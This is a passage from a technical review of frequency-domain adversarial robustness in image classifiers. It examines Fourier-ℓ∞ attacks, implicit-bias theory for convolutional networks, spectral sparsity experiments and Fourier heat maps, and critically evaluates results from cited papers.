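| Training | Unperturbed images | Fourier-ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.78% | 23.40% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 88.25% | 82.33% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 89.69% | 83.86% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 88.51% | 84.17% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 91.08% | 86.84% |

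Adversarial training against other norms made deep convolutional networks much more robust to Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations, which should not happen if natural training had already made them maximally robust. Faghri and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of nonlinear convolutional networks "is not exactly Fourier-ℓ∞". They also interpret the remaining 23% accuracy as a sign of some robustness.

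The conclusion is plausible, but the table does not prove it. A maximally robust classifier keeps every training point correctly labeled up to the largest possible perturbation budget. The theory does not predict how many points stay correctly labeled above that budget, and the paper acknowledges that 8/255 is above it for all five networks. Some of the hardened networks also had extra training data, while the theory compares classifiers trained on the same data.

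In June 2021, Faghri and colleagues issued a revised version with new CIFAR-10 experiments. They looked for the largest budget ε at which accuracy under attack is at most 1% below accuracy on unperturbed images, instead of fixing ε in advance. They list 26 networks, one of which appears to be a duplicate. One was trained naturally, 19 were trained adversarially with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits, and six were trained for robustness to common image corruptions such as noise and blur.

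Networks trained to handle corruptions, without adversarial training, tolerated about as large an ε as the adversarially trained ones, so resisting small Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations doesn't require adversarial training. At ε = 20/255, every network had almost zero accuracy. Faghri describes perturbations of this size as perceptually small and the attack as strong against current robust models.

The near-zero accuracy is surprising given the first table, where four of the hardened networks kept between 82% and 87% accuracy at 8/255. Their accuracy would have to fall to almost zero when the budget grows 2.5 times. That is possible, but the experiments were new, and the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

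### What the test leaves undecided

The RobustBench test includes no fully connected networks, so it cannot test the prediction that convolutional networks withstand larger Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations than fully connected ones. Without that comparison, the ε that a convolutional network tolerates is hard to interpret, because the value to expect from a network without convolutions is unknown.

Nearly all the networks in the test also had special training. The theorem is about the solutions gradient descent reaches on unmodified data. Adversarial training changes the objective, and training on corrupted images changes the data, so the similar results for these two groups are weak evidence of what convolution contributes. Only the naturally trained network comes close to the theorem's setting, and a single network isn't enough to show the effect of an architecture.

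The theorem also concerns training points, but the experiment used test images. A network can have large margins around the images it trained on and small ones around new images.

The 1% criterion depends on the few correctly classified images closest to the decision boundary. Before the attack, a network with 95% accuracy probably gets some borderline images right that a network with 88% accuracy gets wrong. Those images count against only the more accurate network, so the criterion may make networks that lost accuracy in adversarial training look more robust by comparison.

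A more direct test would be to train convolutional and fully connected networks on the same images with the same optimiser until both fit the training set, and then measure each network's margin, the size of the smallest successful perturbation around the training images, in both the Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ2 measurement is needed because one network may be harder to fool in every norm, for reasons unrelated to frequency. The theory predicts that the ratio of the Fourier-ℓ∞ margin to the ℓ2 margin will be larger for the convolutional network.

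### Later attacks with a norm of their own

Most other frequency attacks do not define their budget in the frequency domain. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method: transform the image, select or reweight some of its frequencies, compute the gradient through the inverse transform, and then project onto an ordinary ℓp limit on the pixels. They object that this constraint does not match how the attack constructs the perturbation. For example, if the projection clips a single wave to ±ε, the flattened wave contains frequencies that the attacker did not choose.

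The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack doesn't have this problem, since its step and projection follow from the same norm. Kouni and colleagues derive an attack in a similar way for Gabor frames, which are collections of short waves, each with a position and a frequency. A frame contains more waves than the image has pixels. The perturbation δ must satisfy δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M gives less weight to waves that overlap heavily with others. The steepest step is proportional to M⁻¹g.

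On RobustBench networks, the Gabor attack was more effective than existing pixel-based and frequency-based attacks, including when perturbations created on one network were used against another. Part of this advantage could come from the budget, because a limit of ε on the Gabor norm allows a different amount of change than a limit of ε on each pixel. The results also do not test the prediction about convolutional margins, because the linear theorem does not cover the Gabor norm. This is a weighted ℓ2 norm, so the attack's step depends on the strength of the gradient as well as its phase.

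### Why the proof does not extend to nonlinear networks

The proof of maximal robustness relies on the fact that a perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score by w·δ for every image. In a nonlinear network, the change in score, φ(x + δ) − φ(x), also depends on the image x.

Faghri and colleagues recover part of the argument for classifiers that are exactly linear within some distance of every training point. Provided that the perturbations stay within that distance, the most robust of these classifiers is the one that allows the largest ε with

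yᵢφ(xᵢ) > ε·‖∇φ(xᵢ)‖∗ for every training point i,

where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. For a Fourier-ℓ∞ attacker, this is the sum of the magnitudes of the input gradient's Fourier coefficients. If the gradient also has the same dual norm near all the data, the problem reduces to maximising the margin, as in the linear case.

The argument fails if the classifier's slope changes before the perturbation reaches the boundary. Suppose the score at a training point is 1 and falls by 0.1 per unit of perturbation. The formula puts the boundary 10 units away. But if a ReLU switches on after one unit and the score then falls by 5 per unit, the boundary is only 1.18 units away. Gradient masking is an extreme case, in which the gradient is almost zero at the data points and the function curves sharply a little further out. It also undermines the experiments, because an attack that follows gradients can fail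 on such a network and make it look robust.

Even for a locally linear network, there is a second gap, because the inequality identifies the most robust classifier but does not show that training finds it. Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem fills this gap in the linear case. For nonlinear networks in general, Faghri and colleagues leave open how the optimiser's bias interacts with explicit weight penalties. Several networks may minimise the penalised loss equally well, and the optimiser then determines which one training reaches. Faghri expects that a nonlinear theory may need very different mathematics and take years to develop.

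A linear classifier reaches maximal robustness with a suitable penalty on its weights, as long as the penalty is small enough. One of Faghri's experiments on CIFAR-10 suggests that deep networks behave differently. It used TRADES, a training method that penalises a network for changing its output when an attacker perturbs the image's pixels. Robustness got worse as this penalty shrank. Faghri hypothesises that a large enough network, trained for long enough and with the right ε, would behave more like the linear classifier.

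## Do nonlinear convolutional networks learn sparse frequency features?

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Using Learning Dynamics to Explore the Role of Implicit Regularization*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks on the same images, a comparison missing from the RobustBench tests. They compared the spectra of each network's weights and of the perturbations that fool it. The revised journal version, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, covers five datasets.

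On CIFAR-10, networks with full-width filters did learn sparser spectra than fully connected ones, with or without ReLUs. Networks with small filters did not.

### Four ways to connect a layer

The experiments compare four architectures, which differ in how many pixels feed each hidden unit and in whether units at different positions share weights.

| Architecture | Inputs to each hidden unit | Weights shared across positions |
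|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Whole image | No |
| Locally connected | Small patch | No |
| Full-width convolution | Whole image | Yes |
| Bounded-width convolution | Small patch | Yes |

The researchers trained each architecture with one or three hidden layers, with and without ReLUs, and tuned only the learning rate. Most of the linear networks reached 41% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the locally connected one reached 35% and the full-width one with three hidden layers reached 36%. The researchers then attacked all 10,000 test images. PGD with a pixel ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 1,000 steps fooled nearly every network on every image.

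These networks fall outside Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem even without ReLUs. They have ten outputs, and no linear classifier comes close to separating the CIFAR-10 training images. They also have three input colours and 32 filters per layer, where the theorem has one of each, but this difference probably matters little. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, proved that with a single input channel, extra filters leave the penalty of a two-layer linear network unchanged. With three colours and full-width filters, the penalty is the sum over frequencies of the ℓ2 norm of the three colour coefficients, so it still favours few frequencies. The proof needs very many filters, but they conjecture that three are enough.

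### Reading the weights off a trained network

For a linear network, Ortega Caro and colleagues wrote each convolution as a matrix and multiplied the matrices together. Each row of such a matrix holds the same filter, moved along by one pixel. The smoothing filter from the first section, which takes half of each pixel and a quarter of each neighbour, becomes

(½, ¼, 0, ¼)
(¼, ½, ¼, 0)
(0, ¼, ½, ¼)
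(¼, 0, ¼, ½).

If the final layer uses only the first pixel of the result, the end-to-end weights are the first row. A ten-class network has ten such weight vectors, one per class.

For ReLU networks, Ortega Caro and colleagues used the input gradient instead of the matrix product. They confirmed that the two match up to a constant in linear networks. A ReLU network is linear only while the same ReLUs stay off, and which ones are off depends on the image, so each image has its own gradient.

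### Sparse with wide filters, not with small ones

Ortega Caro and colleagues report these norms for the weights of the linear networks. The last column is the first norm divided by the second, which removes the effect of overall scale. A lower ratio means the weights are concentrated in fewer frequencies.

| Linear network | Fourier-ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 2232 | 547 | 4.1 |
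| Full-width, one hidden layer | 1598 | 545 | 2.9 |
| Bounded-width, one hidden layer | 2623 | 501 | 5.2 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 2168 | 554 | 3.9 |
| Full-width, three hidden layers | 1418 | 523 | 2.7 |
| Bounded-width, three hidden layers | 2392 | 498 | 4.8 |

The full-width network's Fourier-ℓ1 norm is 28% lower than the fully connected network's, while their ℓ2 norms are almost the same. So the predicted bias appears even though the data violate the theorem's main assumption.

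The effect of depth is less clear. In theory, extra layers should make full-width networks sparser and have no effect on fully connected ones. The ratio fell by about 8% for the full-width network and 4% for the fully connected one, a small difference, and the deeper full-width network was also less accurate. The perturbations match the prediction more closely. Their Fourier-ℓ1 norm fell from 376 to 265 for the full-width network and stayed at about 505 for the fully connected one.

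The bounded-width network is the one that resembles practical networks, and its norm is higher than the fully connected network's. Its weights are therefore not sparser, but it would be rash to call them denser, because the gap of 391 is only a little larger than the reported spread of 331 in the bounded-width figure. Ortega Caro and colleagues caption the results as showing smaller norms in convolutional models, but this is true only of the full-width ones.

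### Why small filters lose the sparsity

Jagadeesan and colleagues' analysis explains this failure. For any filter size, they calculate the smallest sum of squared parameters that lets a two-layer linear network produce given end-to-end weights w. With full-width filters, this minimum is proportional to the Fourier-ℓ1 norm of w, as in the theorem. With single-pixel filters, it is proportional to the ℓ2 norm, as in a fully connected network. Sizes in between give a norm between the two.

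For a 32 × 32 image in one colour, their formulas give these costs for two weight vectors of length 1:

| Filter size | Equal weight on all pixels (one frequency) | All weight on one pixel (all frequencies) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2 | 64 |
| 3 × 3 | 21.3 | 64 |
| 1 × 1 | 64 | 64 |

The penalty for using a single frequency is 32 times smaller than the penalty for using all of them with full-width filters, but only three times smaller with 3 × 3 filters. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the penalty for a filter with K weights is always within a factor of √K of the penalty for a single-pixel filter, so for a 3 × 3 filter it is never far from a plain ℓ2 penalty. One would then expect a bounded-width network to have about the same sparsity as a fully connected one.

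Some of this result seems to carry over to ReLU networks, although training does not always reach the smallest possible parameters. Jagadeesan and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The sum of squared parameters after training was about 10.6 with 1 × 1 filters, 4.9 with 3 × 3 filters and 3.9 with 8 × 8 filters. Increasing the number of filters from one to eight hardly changed the sum.

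### ReLU networks and their perturbations

For nonlinear networks, Ortega Caro and colleagues report the norms of the adversarial perturbations instead of the gradients:

| ReLU network | Fourier-ℓ1 norm of perturbations | ℓ2 norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width | 405 | 20.6 | 19.7 |
| Fully connected | 534 | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| Locally connected | 588 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| Bounded-width | 665 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
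| ResNet18 | 627 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| VGG19 | 651 | 23.3 | 27.9 |

The order is again full-width, fully connected, bounded-width, as in the linear networks. ResNet18 and VGG19, two standard deep networks with small filters, are close to the simple bounded-width network. The caption again says that both kinds of convolutional network have smaller norms, but the bounded-width value again contradicts this.

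Ortega Caro and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between the spectra of the perturbations and the weights. This correlation is 1 if both spectra rank the frequencies in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It was modest, ranging from 0.24 to 0.50 across the architectures. ReLUs do not explain this, because the correlation was lower without them in all seven architectures.

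The attack probably accounts for part of the mismatch. An ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier uses only the signs of the weights. For example, the weights (5, 3, 1, 3) have Fourier coefficients 6, 2, 0 and 2, but their signs, (1, 1, 1, 1), contain only frequency 0. An attack on a ten-class network also uses the difference between two classes' weights, which can have a different spectrum from either. The perturbation norms are therefore indirect evidence about what a ReLU network has learned. Caro and colleagues later measured the gradients too, and reported that the contrast between full-width and fully connected networks also holds in ReLU networks.

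The input gradient may also be the wrong place to look for sparsity in a nonlinear network. *DC is all you need* (2024) derives how a ReLU changes a signal's spectrum. The ReLU keeps the original frequencies and adds higher ones and a constant. For example, it turns the fastest wave on four pixels, (−1, 1, −1, 1), into (0, 1, 0, 1), which is half the original wave plus a constant of ½. So a network could use few frequencies internally while its output depends on many frequencies in the image. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (2024) gives a theory along these lines, in which convolutional networks whose weights are close to the smallest possible pass the input through an inner representation that uses only a few frequencies. This sparsity is different from the kind in the linear theorem, and it doesn't imply that adding a few waves to the image will fool the network.

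### Signals hidden in the spectrum

Besides measuring the norms of trained networks, Ortega Caro and colleagues tested more directly what networks learn during training by adding an artificial clue about the class to every image.

For each class, they drew a random number for every Fourier coefficient in all three colour channels, scaled the numbers down and set most to zero. They added the resulting pattern to the spectrum of every training and test image of that class. A network that learns these patterns can classify the test images without using the objects in them. Since the linear networks can all represent the same classifiers, differences in their accuracy must come from training.

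The first version of the test used sparse signals, in which each coefficient was kept with a fixed probability, independently of the others. At a probability of 1%, about 31 of the 3,072 coefficients would remain, scattered over all frequencies. A network biased towards few frequencies should find such a signal easily. Caro and colleagues say that both full-width and bounded-width networks exploited hidden signals more than the other networks did, and attribute this to a sparse frequency bias. That explanation is doubtful for bounded-width networks, because their measured weights were not sparse.

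The second version confined the signal to a ring of frequencies, at 10–20%, 40–50% or 80–90% of the highest frequency. Caro and colleagues report these test accuracies for linear networks:

| Linear network | No signal | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width, one hidden layer | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width, three hidden layers | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
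| Locally connected, one hidden layer | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected, three hidden layers | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Bounded-width, one hidden layer | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Bounded-width, three hidden layers | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The earlier paper also included a fully connected network, which reached 41% on the high band. So the full-width and fully connected networks barely used the high-frequency signal, while the bounded-width network with three hidden layers relied on it almost completely. This difference is the strongest evidence in either paper that architecture affects which frequencies a network learns.

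The table supports only the conclusion that small shared filters make medium and high frequencies easier to learn than the other designs do. It is not evidence for sparsity, because the full-width networks have the sparsest weights and did no better than the fully connected one. Nor does it show that small filters favour high frequencies over low ones. Every network learned the low-band signal perfectly, and the bounded-width network with one hidden layer did far better on the low band than on the high one. Comparing bands is also risky because the rings differ in size. If the highest frequency is 16 cycles, the low ring has roughly 24 coefficients per colour and the high ring roughly 137.

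Caro and colleagues take the test as evidence that the bias extends to nonlinear models. But the networks in the table are linear, so the evidence for ReLU networks still comes from the perturbations and gradients.

### Does a small filter force high frequencies?

Caro and colleagues use the uncertainty principle to explain the high-frequency bias. A pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies, so they argue that a smaller filter must have more of its energy in high frequencies, and that this carries over to the end-to-end weights.

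The first half of the argument is sound but limited. The proof takes its inequality from *On uncertainty principles in the finite dimensional setting* (Ghobber and Jaming, 2009). A step in that paper's derivation shows that if a filter has s nonzero weights on a grid of d pixels, any set of m frequencies holds at most a fraction sm/d of its energy (the sum of squared magnitudes). A 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 grid can therefore have at most 9 × 25/1024, or 22%, of its energy in the 25 lowest frequencies, and at least 78% must be in higher frequencies.

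But the same limit applies to any 25 frequencies, including the 25 highest, so it forces energy to spread without favoring low or high frequencies. A 3 × 3 filter with nine equal weights blurs the image and has about 85% of its energy in the lowest-frequency quarter of the spectrum. Flipping the signs of its weights in a checkerboard pattern moves that 85% to the highest-frequency quarter without changing the filter's size.

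In practice, this spread means that a small filter meant for one band of frequencies also responds to others, as Tomen and van Gemert (2021) describe in *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs*. They used larger filters whose weights taper off towards the edge, and found higher accuracy on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and more robustness to various attacks.

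To go from one filter to the whole network, Caro and colleagues bound the low-frequency share of the end-to-end weights by the product of the layers' shares, which would mean that stacking layers shifts energy to higher frequencies. But the bound holds only for the raw norms, not for the shares. Suppose the spectrum has one low and one high frequency, and two filters each have 80% of their energy at the low one. Applying them in sequence multiplies their energies at each frequency, so the combined filter has 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of its energy at the low frequency. Stacking filters that favour low frequencies therefore strengthens the preference. The proof also leaves out the final layer, which can have any spectrum.

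In linear networks with full-width filters, the direction of any bias comes from the data, and a symmetry argument extends this to small filters. Flip the sign of every second pixel in all training images, in a checkerboard pattern, and do the same to the initial weights of every filter and of the final layer. All scores stay the same, so training proceeds exactly as before, except that the end-to-end weights carry the checkerboard too. On an image with an even number of pixels per side, this swaps low and high frequencies. If a network has a high-frequency bias on ordinary photographs, then, it must have a low-frequency bias on the flipped ones, whatever the width of its filters. (The argument fails with ReLUs, which treat positive and negative values differently.)

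Yun and colleagues worked out an example of this, using a two-layer linear network with filters two pixels wide and a single training point x with label +1. If the products of neighbouring pixels add up to a positive number, as they do when neighbours tend to have the same sign, the weights end up in the direction of a smoothed copy of x. If the sum is negative, they end up in the direction of a sharpened copy. For x = (8, 2, 0, 2), the direction is (5, 3, 1, 3), in which smoothing has weakened the higher frequencies. Flipping the signs to get x = (8, −2, 0, −2) changes the direction to (5, −3, 1, −3), in which the lower frequencies are weaker. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are mostly similar, so this small filter would favour low frequencies.

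### The locally connected control and MNIST

Caro and colleagues trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using seven filter widths from 3 to 32 pixels. The high-frequency share of the end-to-end weights fell as the filters grew, and this trend was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

The locally connected network helps separate the effect of small patches from that of weight sharing. Its units have the same small patches as the bounded-width network's, so the uncertainty principle applies equally to both. If small patches were enough, both networks should show the same bias. Caro and colleagues compared their half-power frequencies, the frequency below which half of the energy lies, and found that the locally connected networks had clearly lower ones, in both weights and perturbations. In the hidden-signal test, the locally connected network with three hidden layers reached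 55% on the high band, against 98% for the bounded-width one. Small patches alone had a small effect, but most of the bias required weight sharing as well. Caro and colleagues name weight sharing as part of the cause, but the uncertainty principle doesn't explain what it contributes.

The half-power comparison has a weakness. It averages over depths and over linear and ReLU networks, but the ReLU networks differ in accuracy, which may be linked to frequency. On CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues list accuracies of 66% for the bounded-width network with three hidden layers, 58% for the locally connected one, 52% for the full-width one and 51% for the fully connected one. When they attacked a ResNet18 at successive stages of training, the perturbations were large and low in frequency early on, then became smaller and higher in frequency as accuracy improved. A network that has learned more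 may simply depend more on fine detail. The hidden-signal test avoids this problem because its linear networks all started with accuracies between 40% and 43%.

If small filters force a frequency bias through the uncertainty principle, the bias should also appear on MNIST, where the filters are as small as on CIFAR-10. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the perturbation spectra of the linear architectures on MNIST, which they attribute to the digits consisting mainly of low frequencies. Failed training does not explain the result, since every linear network in the later paper classified 91% to 92% of the digits correctly. Caro and colleagues likewise found that MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, departed from the pattern of the other three datasets.

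Caro and colleagues still describe the bias as independent of the dataset, but their results on MNIST and FashionMNIST make this hard to accept. The evidence better supports their narrower claim that convolutional networks with small filters are biased towards high frequencies when the images contain useful information there. Why weight sharing makes that information easier to learn remains unexplained. The near-ℓ2 penalty can explain the difference between small and full-width filters, but a fully connected network also has an ℓ2 penalty, and it did not use the high-frequency signal.

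## Measuring sensitivity one frequency at a time

The linear theory predicts that convolutional networks should be sensitive to waves at only a few frequencies. To test this, one adds a single wave to a set of test images, counts the errors, and repeats the process for every other frequency. This requires no gradients or access to the weights. Yin and colleagues ran this test in 2019 and called the resulting picture a Fourier heat map.

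### How to make a Fourier heat map

For each frequency (i, j), the method needs a basis image U. This is a real-valued pattern for one colour channel, with an ℓ2 norm of 1 and nonzero Fourier coefficients only at (i, j) and its mirror partner. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, write the same pattern as an explicit wave, which for an image of N × N pixels is

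U(x, y) = A·cos(2π(ix + jy)/N − φ).

The amplitude A, which is √2/N for nearly all frequencies, makes the norm equal to 1, and the phase φ sets the position of the crests. The map then takes five steps:

1. Choose a size v and keep it the same for all frequencies.
2. Build U for one frequency (i, j).
3. For every test image, draw a random sign r (+1 or −1) for each colour channel and add r·v·U to that channel.
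4. Classify the perturbed images and compute the share of wrong labels.
5. Colour the cell at (i, j) according to this error, and go on to the next frequency.

A frequency and its mirror partner give the same wave, so the map is symmetric about its centre. A 32 × 32 grid has 514 distinct waves, so a map based on 1,000 images takes 514,000 classifications.

Yin and colleagues' definition does not specify the phase, while Soklaski and colleagues use one fixed phase for a whole map. Flipping the wave's sign moves its crests by half a cycle, so each cell of the map averages over only two positions of the wave.

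Yin and colleagues used waves with a norm of 4 per channel on CIFAR-10. This gives an amplitude of 45 on the 0–255 scale, 90 times what the Fourier-ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows for a single wave. Soklaski and colleagues compare the visual effect to that of the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of CIFAR-10 test images degraded by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. For ImageNet, with 224 × 224 pixels, Yin and colleagues used a norm of 15.7, which gives an amplitude of about 25.

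### The maps from 2019

On CIFAR-10, a naturally trained network made many errors when waves of any but the lowest frequencies were added to the images. Yin and colleagues compared it with two others of the same architecture, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. On ImageNet, networks trained naturally and with Gaussian noise differed in the same way.

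Part of the difference at the lowest frequencies arises because the maps plot total error, including errors the networks make without any added wave. The naturally trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 3.7% of unperturbed images and the adversarially trained one 12.7%, so the second network's map starts higher at every frequency. But results on fog, which changes images mainly at low frequencies, suggest that the added sensitivity is real. Fog lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points for the naturally trained network, 15 for the adversarially trained one, and 22 for the one trained with Gaussian noise.

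The ImageNet maps at norm 15.7 show only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, which reach 31 cycles across the image, while the highest frequency is 112 cycles. "All but the lowest" therefore refers to the lower part of the spectrum. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) tested higher frequencies in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* and found that ImageNet networks were sensitive to low and middle frequencies but relatively robust to high ones.

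Some waves of norm 15.7 cut ImageNet accuracy from 76% to below 30%. At norm 24, an amplitude of about 39, certain waves cut it to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. At norm 40, the error was at least 95% over a large area of the map around the lowest frequency. An attacker can pick the cell with the highest error and use its wave as a universal perturbation.

### How the settings change the picture

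Soklaski and colleagues repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10 with waves of several sizes and found that the result depends heavily on the size. Sensitivity to almost every frequency at one size therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that only a few matter. The table gives the error averaged over all waves and, in brackets, the error under the worst wave. AugMix is a training method that blends each image with several randomly transformed copies of itself.

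| Norm per channel | Amplitude (0–255 scale) | Standard training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 24% (83%) | 12% (38%) |
| 2 | 23 | 46% (88%) | 28% (83%) |
| 3 | 34 | 60% (90%) | 42% (89%) |
| 4 | 45 | 68% (90%) | 53% (90%) |

Both networks have errors of 5% to 6% without any wave. At norm 1, the worst wave raises the standard network's error to 83%, but the average wave raises it only to 24%, which is closer to the prediction. At norm 4, many waves raise the error to near 90%, the error of random guessing among ten classes. Errors can hardly rise further, so a map made with large waves makes almost any network look sensitive to every frequency and no longer shows which frequencies matter most.

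When the signs for red, green and blue are chosen independently, a quarter of the perturbed images get the same wave in all three channels. In the rest, one channel has the opposite sign, so the pattern varies mostly in colour and only a ninth of its energy is in overall brightness. Soklaski and colleagues found that waves with the same sign in every channel did more damage at high frequencies, while waves with independent signs did more at middle and low frequencies.

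This can change how robust a defence appears. AugMix looked fairly robust in maps made with random flips, like those in the original AugMix paper and in Yin and colleagues' work, but its error reached 80% under aligned high-frequency waves of norm 2.

Yin and colleagues put the lowest frequency at the centre of the map. Tsuzuku and Sato leave the Fourier coefficients in their usual order, which puts the lowest frequencies in the corners and the highest in the centre. A bright centre therefore refers to low frequencies in the first paper and high frequencies in the second.

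Tsuzuku and Sato plot the fool ratio, the share of images whose label changes, instead of the error. The fool ratio is zero without a perturbation, which avoids unequal starting levels. But it also counts a change from one wrong label to another, or from a wrong label to the right one, as a success for the attacker. Tsuzuku and Sato limit the amplitude of the wave instead of its ℓ2 norm. Their limit of 10/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a norm of about 0.9 per channel, less than a quarter of the norm in Yin and colleagues' maps.

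Each cell comes from a single random batch of images, which adds noise. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a cell is at most 1.6 percentage points. With 128 images, it can be as high as 4.4 points, so small differences between neighbouring cells may be due to chance.

The method also works for outputs other than labels. Yin and colleagues mapped individual layers by measuring how far a wave moves each layer's output. *Neural Image Compression* (Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2023) plots the reconstruction error of image compressors.

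### Reading sensitivity from the gradient

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) replaces the hundreds of test waves with one gradient per image. As in the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack, the magnitude of the gradient's DFT at a frequency shows how fast the loss rises when one adds a small wave of that frequency in the most harmful phase.

For each image, they average the gradient over the three colour channels, apply the DFT and square the magnitudes. They then sum the squares within each ring around frequency zero and divide by the total, leaving out frequency zero. A network's profile is the average of these results over many images, 1,000 in their experiments.

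This measure differs from a heat map in three ways. It describes infinitesimal waves, so it never saturates, but it may miss what happens when waves are large enough to see. It averages the channels, so it detects only waves that are aligned across them. If a wave in red raises the loss as much as the same wave in green lowers it, the two effects cancel. It also divides by the total, which removes the overall strength of the gradient, so a robust network and a fragile one can have identical profiles.

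As in the hidden-signal test, the outer rings contain more frequencies. On a 32 × 32 grid, the ring at radius 14 has about 88, and the ring at radius 2 has 12. A network equally sensitive to every frequency would therefore have a profile that peaks far from zero. This makes a peak at low frequencies strong evidence that the network is more sensitive to them, while a peak at high frequencies is only weak evidence of greater sensitivity there.

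Krishnamachari and colleagues found that naturally trained networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies on ImageNet, and to low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so ring sizes cannot explain why their results differ. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets.

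Heat maps for perturbations of norm 4 showed the same pattern. The CIFAR-10 network made the most errors at middle to high frequencies, while the SVHN network made the most at low to middle frequencies. The average error on CIFAR-10 was 69%, almost the same as in Soklaski and colleagues' test with a different architecture. The average error on SVHN was 23%.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also trained networks with an added loss penalty that pushes the gradient into a chosen frequency band. When they moved the gradient to low frequencies, the errors in the heat map moved there too. This is better evidence that the two methods measure the same property than their agreement on ordinary networks, which could have a common cause.

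Average accuracy over a whole map can be misleading, because low frequencies fill only a small part of the map and a network can raise its average by concentrating its weakness there. On CIFAR-10, the network that the penalty pushed towards low frequencies was most sensitive to them, but its average accuracy under waves of norm 4 was 47%, compared with 31% for the ordinary network.

### Maps of recent networks

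Researchers still use heat maps, mostly to compare training methods. In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) mapped ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of their weights. Relative to the full network, two of the three existing removal methods they tested raised the error on images with a single wave added by about 10% at low frequencies and by less than 4% at high ones. The third raised it by 12% at low frequencies and 15% at high ones, and their own method raised it by 1.9% and 0.1%.

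These are relative increases in error, so the same rise in percentage points counts for less at frequencies where the error is already high. A rise from 10% to 11% is a 10% increase, and so is a rise from 60% to 66%. We therefore can't conclude from the larger numbers at low frequencies that the smaller networks lost more accuracy there.

*FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mapped the frequency sensitivity of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, after training them without labels. Its faster training schedule starts with low-resolution images and later adds patches of noise. Compared with the standard schedule, it gave lower error at low to middle frequencies but more sensitivity at middle to high ones. Yet accuracy rose from 32% to 58% on images with Gaussian noise, which is strong at high frequencies compared with natural images. Both results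 can be right, because Gaussian noise spreads its energy over all frequencies, while each perturbation used to make the heat map puts all its energy into one. The map also used only 500 images.

To test models that answer questions about images, researchers have used noise limited to a band of frequencies instead of single waves. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of two versions of InternVL3, an open model, with noise of constant strength. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the bands where a separate measurement had found the models most sensitive. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports much less difference between frequency bands, with about half of the answers changing under low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise alike.

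### What a map leaves out

A heat map shows the average effect of one wave at a time, but an attacker can combine waves. Suppose a linear classifier for 32 × 32 greyscale images has weights of equal magnitude at all 1,024 frequencies. A perturbation that combines all the frequencies with the right phases changes the score about 23 times as much as the best single wave of the same ℓ2 norm. A map could therefore show low error in every cell even if a perturbation much smaller than those used to make the map fools the network.

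Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a gap of this kind in real networks in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, and trained another adversarially. Both networks' heat maps showed sensitivity to low frequencies. Under 20 steps of PGD with a pixel ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the first network's accuracy fell from 92% to 0.05%, and the second's fell from 82% to 52%.

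A network's frequency profile may accompany robustness without causing it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. They measured each network's reliance on a frequency band as the share of its adversarial perturbations' energy in that band. Reliance on 28 to 56 cycles per image had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. But when they trained ordinary networks to rely on this band, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Pushing networks towards low frequencies improved robustness a little, although it changed their profiles far more than imitating the cortex had.

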